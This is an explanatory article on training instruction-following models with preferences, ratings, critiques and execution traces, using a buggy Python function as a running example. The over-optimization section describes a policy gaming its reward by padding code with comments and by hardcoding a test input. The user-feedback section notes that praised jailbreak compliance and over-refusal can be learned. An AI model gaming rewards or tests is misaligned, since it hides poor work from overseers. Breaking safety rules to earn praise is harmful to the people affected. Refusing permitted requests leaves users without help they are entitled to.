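# Training instruction-following models on critiques, numeric ratings and execution traces instead of pairwise preferences

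## Pairwise preferences and the three alternatives

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model to follow users' instructions. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, so it treats a question as text to continue. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a pretrained model asked "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" After instruction tuning, the same model replies that the capital is Paris.

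The work usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that the prompt's own tokens do not count towards it, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. (Lambert keeps the name "instruction tuning" for this stage alone; the wider sense takes in the second stage too.)

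Supervised fine-tuning can only show the model what to write. It cannot mark an answer as bad or one passable answer as better than another. The second stage, preference training, adds that information. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing training methods on simulated human feedback, defines the procedure formally. The supervised model generates two answers to each instruction, and a single bit records which is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made the recipe standard. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the final round of reinforcement learning.

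### One request, two answers

Suppose a user asks for a short Python function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The model produces two candidates. Answer A:

```
1  def largest(nums):
2      best = nums[0]
3      for n in nums[1:]:
4          if n > best:
5              best = n
6      return best
```

Answer B:

```
1  def largest(nums):
2      best = 0
3      for n in nums:
4          if n > best:
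5              best = n
6      return best
```

Answer B has a bug. It starts from 0, which is larger than any negative number, so on a list of negative numbers it returns 0, which is not in the list. Both functions return 8 on `[3, 8, 5]`, so a hurried judge could easily miss the difference.

A careful judge labels the pair "A is better", and nothing else is recorded. A learner can infer from the label that A has something B lacks, but not which difference mattered. The answers differ on two lines, the starting value and the range of the loop, and the label would be the same if the judge simply preferred code that uses slices. Training needs many pairs, with different bugs and different incidental features, to pick out what the judge cared about.

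### The Bradley-Terry model

Stored labels cover only the answers that somebody compared. To score new ones, developers train a reward model: typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. The usual link between those numbers and the judge's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

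$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the loss for one labeled pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the judge preferred A, and the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.731, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731$, or about 0.313. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.313, and if they were equal, it would be about 0.693. Training lowers the loss by raising A's score relative to B's, and the gradient shrinks as A's lead grows.

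Adding 100 to both scores gives A 102 and B 101, but the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.313, so the data fit both reward models equally well. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states that the score function is fixed only up to a constant shift. Since every comparison is between answers to one prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean that A is good, because the label could be the same whether both answers were excellent or both were broken.

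The formula assumes that each answer has a single hidden quality and that choices are noisy readings of it. If judges mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then settles on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, with the most weight on the pairs that occur most often in the data. That is a reasonable compromise, but nobody could tell from the fitted scores that the judges' preferences were circular.

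### What training does with a score or a pair

The language model in training is the policy, seen as a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Preference training looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference model, usually the supervised one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without it, training can produce a policy whose text scores high but is useless. Lambert's examples of failed training include repeated text and sudden switches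 of language.

Three algorithms account for much of the work in this area.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and compares each score with a second network's prediction. It makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer scored better than predicted, and less likely if it scored worse. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the intended direction, PPO stops pushing it further for that batch, which keeps each update small.

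GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the predicting network and samples several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts at `largest` scores 1 and the others score 0, the correct one is 0.75 above the average and the rest are 0.25 below it, before the division. If all four score 0, the differences are all zero and the reward provides no training signal on that prompt.

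Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs and needs no reward model or fresh samples. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This works only because the loss subtracts one reward from the other, which cancels the leftover constant for each prompt.

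PPO and GRPO take one number per answer, from a reward model or any other source, while DPO takes preference pairs. In their basic forms, none of them can use a written critique or an execution trace directly, so developers must either reduce this feedback to a number or a pair, or train in some other way.

### Ratings, critiques and traces

A numeric rating is a score for one answer on a fixed scale, either overall or for a single quality such as correctness. Lambert gives a simple scale from 1 to 5 and describes each point. A 5 is correct, clear and notably helpful, a 2 is partly correct but confusing or incomplete, and a 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. A rater using this scale might give A a 5 and B a 2. With a separate scale for each quality, B might get 2 for correctness and 5 for clarity.

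Unlike the pairwise label, the ratings show the learner that B is a poor answer, not merely the worse of the two. The separate scores also show that the problem is correctness, but not that the error is on line 2. Ratings also depend on how carefully the rater tests the answers. A rater who tried only `[3, 8, 5]` would give both answers the same score, and converting those ratings into pairs would produce a tie. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) object to numeric ratings partly because discrete scores produce more ties than their own method, which derives a score from a written comment. They also argue that a single number chosen directly by a judge is a poor proxy for the quality of text.

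Many preference interfaces ask the judge to choose a number from 1 ("A is much better") to 5 ("B is much better"). This number is still a preference rather than a rating, because it records how the two answers compare but not how good either one is. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which a judge checks an answer, are more like ratings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision at this stage of training when correctness can't be checked automatically.

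A critique is a free-form written comment on what is wrong or right with an answer and perhaps how to fix it. For B it might read: "This starts `best` at 0, so a list with only negative numbers returns 0. Start from the first element instead." This comment gives the learner the faulty line, the inputs that expose the fault, the reason, and a repair. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), which asked experts to compare responses side by side, argues more generally that open-ended critiques convey strengths, shortcomings and context that preference judgments alone cannot express.

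*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training and prompting with feedback in words, orders training methods by how much they compress the feedback. The least compressed methods train on triples of prompt, full critique and revised answer, while the most compressed reduce the judgment to a single scalar. The survey also notes that models trained on uncompressed critiques may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones. For example, a critic might write that line 4 of B should use `>=` instead of `>`. The advice sounds competent, but the revised function still returns 0 for negative numbers, so a model that trusts the comment learns something false about the bug.

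Execution feedback comes from running the code, and its level of detail varies a good deal. Suppose a test calls `largest([-5, -2, -9])` and expects -2. The simplest feedback is whether each response passes, and here A passes and B fails. This result is about as reliable as the test, and a learner can use it directly as a reward of 1 or 0. The learner can infer that B is wrong on at least one input, but not why.

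An error message adds a little information. B does not crash, so Python raises no error, but a well-written test will print something like "expected -2, got 0". This shows which input failed and what B returned, and the 0 is a fair hint because 0 is not in the list. When a program does crash, the message normally gives the type of error and the line where the run stopped, which may be far from the mistake that caused the crash.

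An execution trace is a step-by-step record of the run: which lines executed, in what order, and what values the variables took. For B on the failing test it looks like this:

```
line 2   best = 0
line 3   n = -5
line 4   -5 > 0 is False
line 3   n = -2
line 4   -2 > 0 is False
line 3   n = -9
line 4   -9 > 0 is False
line 3   loop ends
line 6   return 0
```

Line 5 never runs, so `best` keeps its starting value. A learner that can read the trace can see how the failure happens without a written comment, but it still has to work out the repair. It also needs the test or the user's request, because nothing in the trace marks 0 as the wrong result. On `[3, 8, 5]`, the trace would be just as detailed but wouldn't reveal the fault. Length is also a practical problem. The trace takes nine lines for three numbers, and would take about two million for a list of a million negative numbers.

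Traces and test results also do not show whether the code is readable or suits a beginner, which a judge's preference or a written comment can cover. More text in the signal does not guarantee a better policy after training, because the result depends on what the training method can extract from that text.

### Over-optimization

Each of these signals is a proxy for what the user wants, and training optimizes the proxy. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

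Suppose the judges who compared functions like A and B also liked a line or two of explanation. The reward model learns both preferences, and in effect gives 2 points for a correct function and 0.1 for every line of comments. A correct function with two lines of comments scores 2.2. Because comments raise the score, the policy soon learns to write forty lines of them around every function, and the average reward on the developers' chart rises throughout. A correct function now scores 6.0, but the user has to hunt for the code. Worse, the buggy answer B with forty lines of comments scores 4.0, well above the 2.2 for a correct function with two lines.

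Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, and the fault lies in the reward itself. He describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. This check is probably lenient, because any preference the judges showed in both halves, such as a liking for comments, would have passed into both reward models.

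The KL penalty slows the process by lowering the policy's reward as it moves away from the reference model. Lambert does not consider this a cure and thinks some over-optimization is unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model. Running the code leaves less room for over-optimization but does not prevent it. For example, a function that begins with `if nums == [-5, -2, -9]: return -2` passes the test above but is no better than B on any other list of negative numbers.

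Anyone who wants to train on one of these signals must therefore choose one that fits the task, which rules out traces for an essay and makes pass or fail attractive for a function. They must then collect the signal from people, models or test runs at a price they can afford, and either find a training method that accepts it or convert it into something a standard method accepts. Finally, they must test the trained model on first attempts, without feedback, because a model that repairs `largest` when somebody points at line 2 may still write `best = 0` the next time a user asks.

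## Choosing a feedback type

If a program can check the answer, developers should usually start with tests, which cost little to rerun and normally give the same result each time. If not, pairwise preferences are a sensible default. Ratings and critiques are worth their higher cost only when the developer needs information that preferences don't record.

| Situation | First choice | Source | Reason |
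|---|---|---|---|
| Tests can check the answer, and the model passes some of them | Pass or fail | Program | The result works directly as a reward and needs no annotator |
| Tests can check the answer, but the model fails almost every time | Error messages or traces, as text | Program | A reward that is always 0 teaches nothing, while the text can show where the run went wrong |
| Essays, advice or chat, where the aim is better answers overall | Pairwise preference | Paid annotators, or a model that developers have checked against them | The judgment is quick, and standard training methods accept it |
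| The developer must know whether answers are good enough, or must balance accuracy against brevity | Numeric ratings, one per quality | Trained annotators with a description of each point on the scale | A preference between two bad answers looks the same as one between two good answers |
| The model keeps making a fault that experts can explain | Critiques | Experts | A comment can name the fault and the repair, which repays the writing time if the training method can use text |
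| Code must be correct and also readable | Pass or fail, then preferences among the programs that pass | Program and paid annotators | Tests miss style, and judges miss bugs |
| A live product has many users and little money for annotation | Follow-up messages, after filtering | Users | The messages already exist and reflect real requests, but many contain no clear verdict |

### What one judgment can carry

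A pairwise label can carry at most 1 bit of information, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A rating from 1 to 5 can carry at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, and five such ratings, each on a separate quality, can carry at most 11.6 bits in total. A judge reaches these limits only by making no mistakes and using every point on the scale equally often.

In practice, ratings cluster in a narrow part of the scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and GPT-3.5, used as a second rater, gave most of them a 5 or a 6. A rater who only chooses between 5 and 6 supplies at most 1 bit of information per answer, the same maximum as a pairwise label.

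A pass/fail test result also carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when half of all attempts pass. If 1 attempt in 100 passes, the average falls to about 0.08 bits per run, because nearly every run fails, as the developer expected.

Critiques and traces have no such small limit, but the number of bits is a poor guide to their value, since a long trace may mostly repeat the same two lines. A better guide is how far a signal narrows down the possible repairs. The critique of answer B, the buggy version of `largest`, narrowed them down more than the much longer trace did.

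### Time and agreement

Bansal and colleagues paid crowdworkers $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. If all of that went on wages, each judgment took about 33 seconds, for answers of roughly 50 words. GPT-3.5 was far cheaper, at about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. Its comparisons cost about twice as much because the researchers ran each one twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Comparisons can also require more judgments. Rating five answers to one prompt takes five judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten.

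Written feedback takes longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 prompts, each with two answers. Under the guidelines, annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales, write 50 to 250 words on each answer's helpfulness, state a preference, and justify it in 10 to 50 words. The two critiques therefore total 100 to 500 words, which probably take several minutes to write, on top of the reading. Three to five people judged each pair. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science subset and work experience in software engineering for the code subset.

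Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the HelpSteer3 preferences, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. That is very high, but they calculated it after removing outlying votes and the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Bansal and colleagues used no such filter, and a fourth crowdworker in their study matched the majority of three others on only 62.7% of comparisons, even though a tie called by just one side counted as half a match. On ratings, the fourth worker differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points on the 7-point scale. These figures use different units, so they can't show which signal is more reliable.

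Critiques have no equally simple measure, since two comments can name different faults and both be right.

Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they measured the right thing. HelpSteer3's guidelines for code annotators included comments and coding style as criteria alongside correctness. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on the code subset alone scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where the model must pick the correct one of two answers and guessing would score about 50%. They suspect that the attention to style caused the low score. If they are right, preferences are a reasonable supplement to tests but a poor substitute for them.

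### When ratings and preferences disagree

Ratings convert easily into preferences, since an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4 and equal ratings tie. Bansal and colleagues tested whether these preferences match the ones judges give when they compare the same answers directly. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated answers one at a time and another 13 compared them in pairs, which gave 500 pairs with both kinds of judgment. GPT-3.5 both rated and compared the answers in 42,000 pairs.

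| Verdicts from ratings and from direct comparison | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie under one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The study found that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner; outright reversals were much rarer. Even when both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time when people judged and slightly more often when GPT-3.5 did. Overall agreement was only a little above chance, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would have matched on about 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

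Differences between people explain some of this, because the raters and the comparers were separate groups, but they can't explain the GPT-3.5 figures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that judges attend to different qualities under each method. In one example, the comparers liked an answer for its density and the raters marked it down for that. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings made with both answers side by side. These disagreed with the one-at-a-time ratings on 58% of pairs, so choosing a number instead of a winner is not the whole cause. Seeing the other answer may change the judgment, or the judgments may be noisy.

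The disagreement also affected the evaluation of trained systems. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model was very slightly ahead. A team that tests its model with the same kind of judgment it trained on may therefore overstate the gain.

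These results all date from 2023 and come from much weaker models. GPT-4 already did somewhat better, with 50% disagreement, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest. HelpSteer3 avoids most contradictions by having the same annotator give both the rating and the preference, and by requiring the two to match. "Slightly better" requires helpfulness ratings no more than 1 point apart, and "much better" requires a gap of at least 2. The drawback is that the ratings are no longer independent evidence for the preference.

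### How much do scores and comments add to a vote?

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey posted as a preprint in August 2026 and not peer-reviewed, estimates what each signal in HelpSteer3 contributes. It measures how well an annotator's binary preference, score and written justification predict the majority preference for the same pair of answers.

A sentence-embedding model with fixed weights turns each justification into 384 numbers. A logistic regression, which is a simple classifier that weighs and adds up its inputs, then predicts the majority. The estimate of mutual information, the amount that input $X$ reveals about target $Y$, is

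$$\hat I(Y; X) = \hat H(Y) - \widehat{\mathrm{CE}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $\hat H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the input, and $\widehat{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the classifier's average log loss, in bits, on data it did not train on. If the majority favors each side half the time, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A classifier that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.47 bits, so its input supplies 0.53 bits of information about the target. The survey measures what the justification adds by comparing the loss with and without it, keeping the preference and the score as inputs in both cases.

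By this measure, the binary preference supplies most of the information needed to recover the majority, and scores and language add only a modest amount. The survey concludes that binary labels are often efficient for broad alignment and language is more useful for targeted improvement, but that the value of a signal depends on the objective.

The design of the target nearly guarantees the main result. The majority includes the annotator's own vote, so even if three people voted by tossing coins, any one vote would match the majority 75% of the time and supply about 0.19 bits of information about it. HelpSteer3 strengthens this link by keeping the three votes that agree most and dropping the pair if those votes span more than 2 points on a scale of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Since −1 and 1 are 2 points apart, the remaining votes can point in opposite directions only if all three are −1 or 1.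 In every other case, all three votes favor the same response, so any one of them determines the majority.

Even the split votes may drop out of the analysis. Two votes of 1 and one of −1 average to 0.33, which is rounded to 0 in the dataset and counts as a tie. If an analysis left out ties, every binary vote would match the majority, so no score or comment could improve the match.

The score is a preference rather than a rating, since the scale above runs from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", though the survey also calls it a "scalar quality score". The analysis therefore provides no evidence on whether rating each answer absolutely would add anything to a preference. A fairer test would leave out the annotator's own vote and predict other people's votes, before any filtering. For critiques, an even better test would measure whether a model can repair the answer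 after reading one.

The survey reports three further figures in support of language feedback, and each needs a caution.

**Strength of preference.** Once the binary preference is known, the justification provides 0.892 bits of information about its strength, out of a possible 1.58 for three levels. In the survey, shuffling the justifications between annotators reduces this to about zero. But HelpSteer3's guidelines require each justification to start by stating that one response is "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, so the probe's result could come from the label in the first sentence.

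**Disagreement.** The survey explains 10.4% of the variation in annotator disagreement, and its main text credits this to language feedback. According to its appendix, however, the prediction uses only the two answers, not the comments, to avoid circularity. The figure is also only 0.6% for general prompts, 1.5% for code and 4.3% for science. The multilingual subset, where votes split more often, reaches 10.4% on its own, so the overall figure may partly reflect how easy it is to tell which answers are not in English.

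**Actionability.** This measure is meant to show that comments point towards the better answer, but it shows only that they are related to the answers they describe. The survey subtracts the embedding of the rejected answer's comment from that of the preferred answer's comment, does the same for the answers themselves, and computes the cosine similarity between the two differences. The average is 0.070, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The effect size (Cohen's $d$, the gap from shuffled data in standard deviations) is a moderate 0.58. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses both differences, so the cosine stays the same. If one answer is a poem and the other a table, comments that mention "poem" and "table" will line up with them whichever one the annotator prefers.

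The survey's practical advice is therefore plausible but largely untested. If a developer only wants to know which of two answers a panel prefers, a binary vote is the cheapest method. The analysis gives no good estimate of what the developer loses by not collecting comments.

### Who or what gives the feedback

Paid annotators can follow detailed guidelines, which makes them the best source when a developer has a particular standard in mind. But their habits still affect the data. In HelpSteer3, one vendor supplied the general, science and code votes, which cluster around "better", and another supplied the multilingual votes, which cluster near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who mixes vendors should check that both vendors' annotators use "much better"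 to mean the same thing.

Users' follow-up messages cost nothing extra to collect, but estimates of how often they contain feedback differ widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. In the part from WildChat, a collection of chats with a free assistant, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a model sort 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection and found no explicit verdict in about 82%, a negative one in 17% and a positive one in 1%. The gap probably comes mostly from definitions. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback, which includes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", though a stricter reader would call that a new request.

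Praise is rare and can mislead. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Users were praising the model for complying, so training on praised answers could teach it to break those rules.

Complaints contain more usable information for developers, but early results were mixed. Liu and colleagues took requests that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model write two new answers to each, one using the complaint and one using only the request. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in only 19% of cases, or 48% when it could also see the complaint. Training on the content of complaints helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex ones of WildBench.

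Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault. They planted errors in 2,000 answers, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. On 1,000 real complaints, the share rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

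The planted errors are the stronger evidence because the automatic check for a successful fix agreed well with a human annotator on them (kappa 0.81), but much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24). The check on real complaints also measures whether the revision did what the user wanted, which gives a model that has read the complaint an obvious advantage. The experiment shows that models can act on feedback within a conversation, which is useful for creating training examples. It did not test whether training on those examples improves first attempts.

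Many complaints also shouldn't change the model for everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such cases, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone asking the same question.

Refusals need a separate check, because users often complain when a model rightly declines a request. Peng and colleagues built a reward-model dataset of 186,000 user reactions and corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints. Without the corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts where refusal was the right answer, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts, where it should prefer a helpful answer. The correction is worth making, but it can push the reward model towards too many refusals, so a developer should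 measure accuracy on both kinds of prompt.

Models are the cheapest substitute for human judges. Even in 2023, GPT-3.5 matched the human majority on 60.5% of the comparisons collected by Bansal and colleagues, about as often as another person did. But a judge with good average agreement can still do poorly on difficult cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge pairs of revisions in which only the one written with feedback fixed the planted error. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, the judge chose the correct one just 54.6% of the time.

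Gemini 3 Flash also judged Qwen3-8B's revisions. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided and in 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback. Some of that gap may reflect harder problems. Still, a developer who relies on a model for preferences or critiques should have people check a sample of the cases the model could not solve alone, because a random sample will contain mostly easy ones.

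## Training on numeric ratings

A rating can show how good an answer is, which a pairwise preference cannot, but only if all annotators mean the same thing by a 3 throughout the project. Most of the work therefore comes before training, when the developer chooses a scale and the qualities to rate, describes what each score means, collects several ratings per answer, and corrects for annotators who tend to score high or low.

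### Collecting ratings

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset is a reasonable model to copy. About 1,000 annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). A five-point scale is probably enough for most projects. When Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate on a seven-point scale, it mostly used two of the seven scores.

The qualities should be ones that the developer would act on separately. A higher score is not better for every quality. A 4 for correctness is better than a 2, but a 4 for verbosity only means that the answer is long, so adding the two scores makes little sense.

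Each score then needs an anchor, a description that two strangers would apply in the same way. For the correctness of a Python function, the anchors might be:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 4 | Right for every valid input |
| 3 | Right for every valid input, but the explanation contains an error |
| 2 | Right for ordinary inputs, wrong for some valid ones |
| 1 | Wrong for most inputs, though the approach could work |
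| 0 | Wrong throughout, or no function at all |

Answer B, the version of `largest` that fails on negative numbers, gets a 2. Without the anchors, one annotator might give it a 3 because it usually works and another a 0 because it has a bug.

At least three people rated each HelpSteer2 answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt in succession, which Wang and colleagues found gave better calibrated scores. Agreement on helpfulness (weighted kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified edge cases, dropped unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings. It reached 0.791 after they removed the answers that annotators still disagreed on. As with HelpSteer3, some of the final agreement comes from the filtering. The cleaning was also expensive, and about half of all annotations never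 reached the final dataset.

The extra ratings probably helped. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. But HelpSteer2 also has different prompts and stronger answers, so the extra ratings explain only part of the gain. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports a cleaner test using direct preferences for the same answers. Restoring the tasks on which annotators disagreed most lowered a reward model's score from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using every annotation instead of the three that agreed most closely lowered it to 92.3%.

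### Correcting for lenient and harsh annotators

Filtering removes erratic ratings, but it does not help with an annotator who is consistently one point harsher than everyone else. The standard correction assumes that a rating is the sum of three things:

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $b_j$ is the leniency of annotator $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. To estimate the leniency, the developer needs answers that several annotators have rated. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate four:

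| Answer | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Ana's ratings average 1 point higher than Ben's, so the developer subtracts 0.5 from all of Ana's ratings and adds 0.5 to all of Ben's to bring both raters to their joint average. If Ana alone gives answer T a 4 and Ben alone gives answer U a 3, the adjustment makes both ratings 3.5 and removes T's apparent lead.

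Each annotator's leniency must be estimated from answers that both annotators rated. Suppose the other answers Ana rated came from a strong model and her ratings of them average 3, while those Ben rated came from a weak model and his ratings average 1.5. Centering each annotator's ratings on their own average would remove the whole 1.5-point gap, including the half point that reflects a real difference in quality.

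Four shared answers are also too few for a precise estimate. Given the spread of the differences in the table, the estimate of 1 point has a standard error of about 0.4. With 100 shared answers and the same spread, the error would be about 0.08. It also helps to have an expert score some of the shared answers, because the joint average may be too high or too low. If the expert agrees with Ben, the developer should leave his ratings unchanged and subtract 1 point from Ana's.

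Adjusting Ana's ratings by a constant cannot correct them if she is lenient only about code she does not understand. In that case, she needs training or different prompts.

### Fine-tuning on top-rated answers

The simplest way to use ratings is to fine-tune the model on the best answers and ignore the rest. For a threshold $\tau$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\big|\; s(x, y) \ge \tau\big]$$

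which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a filtered dataset. OpenAI used this method, under the name FeedME, for several of its early instruction-following versions of GPT-3. It trained them on human demonstrations together with model answers that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. AlpacaFarm's binary version keeps the preferred answer of each pair instead.

FeedME needs no reward model and is easy to implement correctly, which makes it a good baseline. Its main weakness is that the model learns nothing from low-rated answers. The filter also skews the training set toward easy prompts. If 30% of the model's answers to easy prompts are rated 7, but only 2% of its answers to hard ones are, an even mix of prompts produces a training set in which 94% of the examples are easy. Sampling more answers to the hard prompts reduces the imbalance but requires more ratings.

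### Conditioning on a target score

SteerLM uses every answer by showing the model its scores during training. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the procedure. Developers first train a model to predict the ratings, then use it to score a larger collection of prompts and answers. Finally, they fine-tune the language model to write each answer given the prompt and that answer's scores $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

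After training, the developer adds the desired scores to each prompt, for example correctness 4 and verbosity 1. The model has trained on answers at every level, so even poor answers are useful as examples of low scores. The developer can also change the target scores without retraining, so one model can write short answers for a phone and long ones for a report. As an optional last step, the developer samples answers from the new model, scores them and fine-tunes it again.

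The method is less reliable when developers ask for a combination of scores that is rare in the training data. For example, few training responses may have both the highest complexity score and the lowest verbosity score.

Results from other teams have been discouraging. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM, which differed from the original in several ways, moved far from the supervised model and reached a very high perplexity, a sign that its text had become improbable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler relative of SteerLM, with one control token for good answers and another for bad ones. Methods such as DPO matched or beat it at every model size, though the advantage was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters. Both teams were proposing rival methods. SteerLM is still a common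 baseline, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) used its format of attributes and levels to train one on 361,018 conversations.

### Learning from unpaired good and bad labels

Some ratings are a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. DPO cannot train on these ratings because it needs pairs of answers, but KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) can. KTO is named after the psychologists who showed in their work on gambling that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

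KTO measures how far training has raised an answer's probability, using the log-ratio $r = \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. It compares that with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

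The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off. For example, if all three are 1, $r$ is 1.5 and $z_0$ is 0.5, the loss is $1 - \sigma(1)$, or about 0.27, for a good answer and about 0.73 for a bad one. Training lowers the probability of the bad answer.

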